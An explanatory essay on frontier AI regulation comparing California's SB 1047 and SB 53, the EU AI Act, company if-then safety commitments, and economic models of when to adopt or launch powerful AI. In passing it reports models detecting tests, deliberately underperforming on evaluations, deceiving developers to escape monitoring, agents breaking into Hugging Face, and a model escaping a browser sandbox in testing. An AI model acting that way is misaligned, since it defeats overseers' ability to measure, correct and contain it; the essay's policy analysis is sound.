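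Evidence accumulated after the veto, mostly from the companies. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a specialist test. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google wrote that a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might significantly assist serious cyberattacks within months. Researchers also found that models could often detect when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

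This was the kind of evidence Newsom had requested about AI's trajectory, and it suggested that the danger was growing, although none of it was a catastrophe and a high score on a virology test does not amount to a working weapon. Some of it also supported his criticism of thresholds, because the amount of computation used in training had become a less reliable guide to what a model could do. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power, and new models gained ability by using more computing power while answering questions.

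Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly one year after vetoing the first. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the working group's recommendations and to Congress's failure to legislate. AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how much the legislature removed.

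| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | A protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | A published framework whose standards the company chooses |
| Power to stop a model | Shutdown capability, and no release at unreasonable risk | None |
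| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty for unsafe conduct | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency revises it every year | A state department advises the legislature every year |

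Both bills protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster for researchers. SB 53 adds some useful requirements for large developers. They must follow the frameworks they publish, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and they must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They may not make materially false statements about these risks.

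In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". An earlier version had passed the Senate by 37 votes to none. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

Political feasibility is a better explanation for the weaker law than the new evidence, since Wiener needed the governor's signature and had to reduce opposition. The evidence of danger had grown, so it does not explain why the duty to keep an unsafe model off the market disappeared. Newsom had also criticised a threshold based on size, yet he signed a bill with the same figure of 10^26, and the legislature noted only that smaller models might need another law later. Wiener could fairly answer that passing a modest law was better than having a strict bill vetoed.

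### A law that may record harm too late

SB 53 has a weakness even as a law for collecting evidence. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. SB 53 mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. Developers must report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

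A near miss is the most useful evidence for preventing a first catastrophe, because it reveals a danger without causing the damage. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it would probably count as a safety incident under SB 53 only if it met the conditions for deception. SB 1047's definition covers it much more clearly. The legislature narrowed the definition to reduce the burden on companies, but this also gave up part of the law's purpose.

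Verification under SB 53 is also weak. The three leaders of the working group welcomed the law as a step towards "trust but verify", but their study of the tobacco industry had concluded that transparency is not enough unless independent people check what companies claim. An earlier draft of the bill required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

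California may also be slow to update the law as it learns more. The Department of Technology gives its first advice on the definitions by January 2027, and the legislature must then pass another bill to change them. At the rate of progress METR measured between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the length of tasks the best models can do grows about sixfold between annual reviews.

### New York and Illinois

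Other states took a similar approach. When Bommasani and colleagues finished their work, New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers less time than SB 53 to report a safety incident, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315.

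A company that operates in both California and New York must meet the shorter deadline for any incident that both laws cover, so one state can speed up reporting for the whole country. Most of the binding rules come from the states because the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

### Europe's law of 2021 and its later chapter

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by what people use it for, and banned a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It set strict duties for high-risk uses, including choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, and left most other uses alone. This approach suited a time when most AI systems did one job.

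General-purpose models did not fit properly into the draft because they have no single use. The same program can write poems, screen applicants and find flaws in software. ChatGPT came out while European governments and the Parliament were still amending the text, and in 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for such models. Every provider must document its models and adopt a copyright policy. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

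These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The duties for high-risk uses, the older part of the law, will apply last. They were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law, which The National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. Writing standards is hard to speed up because it takes many steps that must be done in order.

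The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the original proposal. They are also late relative to the harm, because biased hiring software was a known problem before 2021. The chapter on general-purpose models became enforceable less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. It came after the technology but before any catastrophe from it, so it is still early for severe harms.

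The 2021 draft is a clear case of what Ord called nearsightedness. Starting early still helped, though more by preparing Europe to legislate than by describing the danger. When ChatGPT arrived, Europe already had a bill in progress, officials who knew the subject and a set of basic definitions, so it could add a chapter instead of starting again.

### Resilience and harms that allow no second try

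Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public services take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. People should therefore have time to notice and correct problems.

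They also think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. A policy that is right if AI is about to become uncontrollable may be harmful otherwise. Their main example is restricting powerful models to a few approved companies. This would concentrate power and make society depend on those companies' safeguards, so one failure could affect everyone.

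Pre-emptive laws can also target the model when the harm is easier to stop elsewhere. A model receives the same request for an email to a company's staff whether the sender is their manager or a thief. Email filters and checks by banks are better placed to catch the fraud, and they work whichever model the thief used. Narayanan and Kapoor support laws that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these are useful under almost any forecast. Narayanan also reviewed the California working group's draft.

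Resilience, however, requires people who can still recover. A society can repair the damage from a wave of fraud and learn from it to prepare better for the next one, but it cannot do this after an engineered disease has killed most people or after it has lost control of a superintelligence. This point is the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a worldwide ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will reach that position without a long series of smaller failures first. The Hugging Face break-in gives their view some support, since it was a serious failure that people survived and could study. But a danger may come without such a warning if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, as Belrose's critics feared.

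Resilience also requires acting early. Vaccine factories and stronger defences for power grids take years to build, so a government that starts on them after the first attack is too late, just like one that delays a treaty. Legislators who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could still agree on much of this work. They would continue to disagree about restrictions on the models themselves, where the case for acting before any harm occurs depends on how likely an irreversible failure is.

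### A model of adopting a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model how fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful and whose adoption may be irreversible. The 2023 letter partly prompted their question, because they found little economic analysis of whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense. In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good in every sector that uses it, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might find it impossible to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

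If μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, then each year without a disaster lowers the belief according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Let O and N be the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. In a given sector, the new technology produces αN and would do damage of δN after a disaster. The chance that the sector could not switch back is η, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The sector should adopt the new technology when

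αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector. The bracket is the trapped sector's loss, which consists of all future output from the old technology, plus all future damage in excess of what the new one produces.

An invented example shows how this works. The new technology starts out twice as good as the old, which grows by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 5%. There is a 50% chance a disaster is coming, and if one is, it strikes at a rate of 10% a year. Half the sectors using the new technology would be trapped. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times what the new technology produces. The table gives the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology, as long as no disaster has happened.

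| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | New technology grows 3% a year | Grows 4% | Grows 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | 43% | 25% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 100% | 74% | 8% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as people become more confident, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman proved that this pattern is typical. They also proved the more surprising result in the last three columns, that when the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology eventually calls for slower adoption. This is partly because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also moves most of the benefits into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total, while a disaster could lose nearly all of it.

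Private companies will adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If governments cannot set such taxes, the next best policy may be to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

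This conclusion favours Europe's approach of regulating uses, and it supports Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people used a model. It is less helpful for dangers that do not depend on adoption, such as a model that escapes during testing. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure damage in lost goods, which they acknowledge may not suit human extinction.

The result depends most on how people learn. In the basic model, the chance of discovering a disaster in a given year is the same whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so caution does not slow learning. Gans changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn about harms only by watching AI in real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. This is the economists' version of Hanson's and Belrose's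 view that people must see real systems before they can make them safe.

Both kinds of learning probably occur. Laboratories can discover that a model helps with weapons before anyone sells it, but nobody could have learned in a laboratory how chatbots affect a generation of pupils. Adopting AI first where mistakes can be reversed would provide some of the knowledge Gans wants with less risk. In the basic model, society learns only from whether the disaster has struck, but it could learn more from reports of near misses, without a disaster having to happen. That is a strong argument for the approach California chose in SB 53, and for restoring the wider definition of an incident that it dropped.

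## Promises to act when a danger sign appears

Legislators have to set duties before anyone knows when an AI catastrophe might come, or whether one will. If-then commitments avoid part of this difficulty. The people who make one decide now what they will do if an AI system shows a stated capability, and test results determine when they act. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year can therefore support the same promise as someone who expects it in 2060, even though the first expects the promise to bring strict safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

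Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), after helping METR develop the idea in 2023. He now works at Anthropic on the design of its own commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, so his advocacy is informed but not neutral.

### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and very few of them want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to many more people.

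The commitment starts with a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person who has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The developer then needs to test whether the model has crossed the tripwire. The most direct test would be to give such people the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody could responsibly do that. Volunteers could instead attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless germ, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most developers rely on written questions. A model that fails an easy biology test is unlikely to be a good adviser, which is reassuring, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore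 recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory once a model seems close to the tripwire, before it has clearly passed it.

In this example, the developer needs two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it, because a thief could retrain it to answer anything. The developer can test the first safeguard by having specialists try to defeat it, and approve it only if they fail.

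If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Without this requirement to stop, the developer would be promising only to try to have the safeguards ready.

In Arrow and Fisher's terms, an if-then commitment has option value, because the developer learns about the danger first and pays for expensive safeguards only if it turns out to be real. But this works only if the tests detect the danger in time and the developer keeps its word. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and hoped that regulators would turn the best promises into law after about two years. He also thought if-then commitments unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents.

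### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

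The commitment worked at level 3. Anthropic had about twenty months between publishing the policy and first needing these safeguards, in May 2025. It used the time to build classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block those about weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with requiring this work before new models could launch. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's.

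Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic might not be able to provide the safeguards for higher levels on its own. On this last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

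In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic would apply its level 3 protections to more kinds of use. Its industry recommendation is stricter and would probably require security that could resist much stronger attackers.

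Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, in which case it must wait until it can show that the risk is contained or its lead is gone. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. It makes no promise to delay if even one close competitor is careless, which is when the danger is probably greatest.

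Suppose two companies are level with each other and both adopt these rules. If both already have strong safeguards, both must maintain them. But the rules do little to bring about strong safeguards in the first place, because if neither company has them, neither has to stop.

Critics thought Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as it might become hard to keep. In February 2026, Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's account partly supports the critics, since it describes the level 3 safeguards as manageable but says the later ones might be unachievable. In its defence, Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but chose to change the promise openly instead.

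Anthropic could also have foreseen the problem with competitors. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. A 2023 promise with such a clause would have been weaker, but other companies and governments would have known how much they could rely on it. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

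### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk from each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or below.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before anyone outside the company used it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had done so.

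In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

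OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions.

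| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to Medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Released the model with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

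OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It could answer that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. But under that reading, a company can put off halting by taking longer to confirm the level. OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In its favour, it strengthened its controls as soon as it had serious doubts, and the new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

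OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable is also hard to check. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. About one in twelve therefore got past the model's own training, although OpenAI had filters and monitors as further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

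### Tests that cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard it is to interpret tests. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the outcome was ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

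Tests of AI research ability had become similarly unclear. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI then assumes the best result the model might have achieved if it had tried.

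Both companies added safeguards while they were still unsure whether their models were dangerous. This is sensible, because the period of doubt then serves as Karnofsky's buffer. If a model turns out to be harmless, the company has spent money on safeguards it didn't need, but if the company waits for proof, it might learn that the model is dangerous only after an attack.

Precaution is much less effective at persuading other people. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would work much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm and convince competitors and governments to act. It found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to make sacrifices. An if-then commitment can therefore guide a company that is already worried without creating the agreement a wider pause would need.

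### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A company that sets its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so several times, though not always to make them easier to satisfy.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to survive and copy itself without help leads to more tests instead of automatically stricter safeguards | Safeguards come later |
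| October 2024 | Anthropic | An informal estimate replaces a fixed sixfold safety margin in tests | The margin is less certain |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | The Critical level in cybersecurity requires attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems instead of all software | Safeguards come earlier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer one of the tracked risks | No threshold remains |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | The safeguard is weaker |

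Some of these changes reflect learning. Anthropic chose the self-copying threshold as a placeholder and later decided that the ability, at that level, did not justify level 3 safeguards. Collingridge would have approved of correcting this mistake. The removal of persuasion is more doubtful. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, because OpenAI's earlier threshold described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

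The timing of a change can also be suspicious. Two weeks after Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold. The old threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the new one, which is probably harder to reach, is the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Some of the work remained, because Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every significantly more capable model. OpenAI similarly announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported, just when a model might have reached the framework's highest threshold for the first time.

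A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that companies act on the commitments they would have made several years ago. It argues that people in 2020 would have agreed to pause if an AI deceived its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument is useful for checking how far standards have moved, but nobody made those promises, and it is easy to imagine stricter ones than people would have accepted. Some old thresholds were also poor guides to danger, as Anthropic concluded about self-copying.

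A notice period would help to distinguish changes that correct a badly set threshold from changes that evade it. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but would have to wait a year, or get an independent body's consent, before loosening one. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes, but the company may publish them on the day they take effect.

### A safeguard that takes a year to build

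The buffer also has to be large enough for the safeguard to be ready in time. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out cyberattacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Suppose also that the length of attack models can manage doubles every four months, close to the pace METR measured for general tasks between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that the safeguard takes a year to build.

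The model's ability doubles three times in a year, so it grows eightfold while the developer works. The developer must therefore start when the model can manage only 5-hour attacks. The table compares this with starting at 20 hours, half the danger level.

| Months after work starts | Start at 5 hours | Start at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 40 hours: dangerous, with no safeguard |
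| 8 | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours: safeguard ready | 160 hours: safeguard ready |

Starting at the halfway point gives only four months' warning. The developer must then pause for eight months or run a dangerous model without protection. During such a pause, a rival progressing at the same rate becomes four times as capable. A late trigger thus makes the promise harder to keep and the developer more likely to abandon it.

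If L is the time needed to build the safeguard and d is the doubling time, the latest safe starting point is

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−L/d).

The delay between tests counts towards L. If a developer tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, a model might cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. That delay raises L to eighteen months and lowers the trigger from 5 hours to less than 2.

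The formula also requires some of the guessing that if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Planners must estimate how fast one ability will grow over the next year or two, though not when transformative AI will arrive. If they want twelve months' warning and expect the ability to double every seven months, they will set the trigger at about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months instead, they will get only seven months' warning.

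If the trigger is set early, progress may stall before the danger arrives, leaving the developer with a safeguard it did not need. An early trigger is also harder to justify to colleagues, since a model that manages 5-hour attacks may look harmless. Karnofsky points out that some safeguards protect against many dangers. Better security for stored models, for example, is useful whichever threat comes first, so a developer can begin it early and lose little if one forecast is wrong.

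OpenAI had less warning than the example requires. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. If it had waited for the High level before starting a year's work, it would have finished six months late. It had prepared somewhat earlier, and its *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach High. But in April 2025, it left the Critical safeguards unspecified, about sixteen months before it needed them.

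OpenAI then declared its safeguards sufficient less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra. It may have been able to do this because it had strengthened its cyber protections with each launch since February. It may also have set a standard it could meet in the time available. Outsiders could more easily judge which explanation is right if OpenAI had published the standard in 2025, before it had a model waiting for release.

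Nobody knows how long some safeguards will take to build. For the security that RAND considers currently impossible, nobody can calculate a trigger, because building it could take two years or twenty. A developer can start the research now, as Anthropic has with several ambitious security projects. But if the capability arrives first, the developer can honour an if-then commitment only by stopping until the research is finished.

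## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

A developer that stops until its safeguards are ready also has to consider the harm done by the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom weighs those deaths against the chance that a launch kills everyone. Bostrom is a philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and has warned about AI since the early 2000s.

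Bostrom's working paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. He left analysis from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born later, for another time. He also left out several subjects he considers important but hard to reason about, such as the moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he prefers to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. The patient might die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, though the disease continues in the meantime.

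### Launch now or never

People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would end ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

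If x is the probability that a launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true of any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch would be twice as good, and to 93% if it would be ten times as good.

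The 97% figure therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing. It also applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, which is unrealistic because people can launch later, when the risk may be lower.

### The risk at which to launch

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and p the current risk that a launch kills everyone. Safety research reduces p at a rate k. Someone who could launch today can compare launching now with waiting a little longer.

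Each year of waiting gives people one more year of ordinary life. It also lowers the risk by about kp, and since a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years of life, this gain is worth kp/m1. But a fraction m0 of the population dies during the year, and each of those people loses a chance of 1 − p at living 1/m1 years. The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

1 + kp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1.

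Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year (k = 0.105), people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. At a risk of 20%, waiting another year gains about 30.5 years of life per person and loses 28, so waiting is still better. The risk takes 8 months to fall from 20% to 18.6%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

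The table combines launch risks from the formula with waiting times from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on an online forum.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
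| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, but a reader who reran the calculation found that this was a misprint.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should accept a 50% risk at once, before more of them die. If it falls by 90% a year, people should wait until it reaches 1%, which takes less than two years. The longest waits come at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but reaching an acceptable risk still takes a long time.

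The exact waiting time often matters little. With a 20% starting risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives people 1,120 expected years of life, and waiting 8 months, the optimal delay, adds less than one year. Waiting five years gives about 27 fewer years (2.4%) than the optimal delay but lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%. Anyone who gives even slight weight to something the model omits could reasonably wait much longer.

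The model also overestimates deaths in the near future. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right life expectancy. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population because most people are still fairly young. At that rate, the formula gives a launch risk of 6%, and the wait from an initial risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten this wait somewhat, but it would still last years. His more elaborate versions use the same constant rate, so their waiting times are probably also too short.

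### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a benefit the later it comes. If they discount each future year by 3%, 1,400 years of life are worth 32.6 present years, while 40 years are worth 18.2. The reward for a successful launch is then less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times. The limit for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

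Discounting lengthens the wait in this version because the reward lies mostly in the distant future, while the danger is immediate. The effect is greatest where safety improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years. If the risk starts at 80%, the best wait rises from 14 years to 76.

If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because impatient people don't want to postpone the improvement. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should not launch while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. They have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, and a short wait improves their chances.

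Most people would refuse to bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. To account for this, Bostrom then uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A life twice as long is worth 1.67 times as much, so a person needs at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet.

The table from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how each change affects the wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

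| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life is twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Risk aversion makes less difference than one might expect. If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, risk-averse people would launch once it fell to about 21%, and risk-neutral people at about 25%. Even 21% is far more risk than most people would accept from any other technology.

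### A burst of progress once AGI exists

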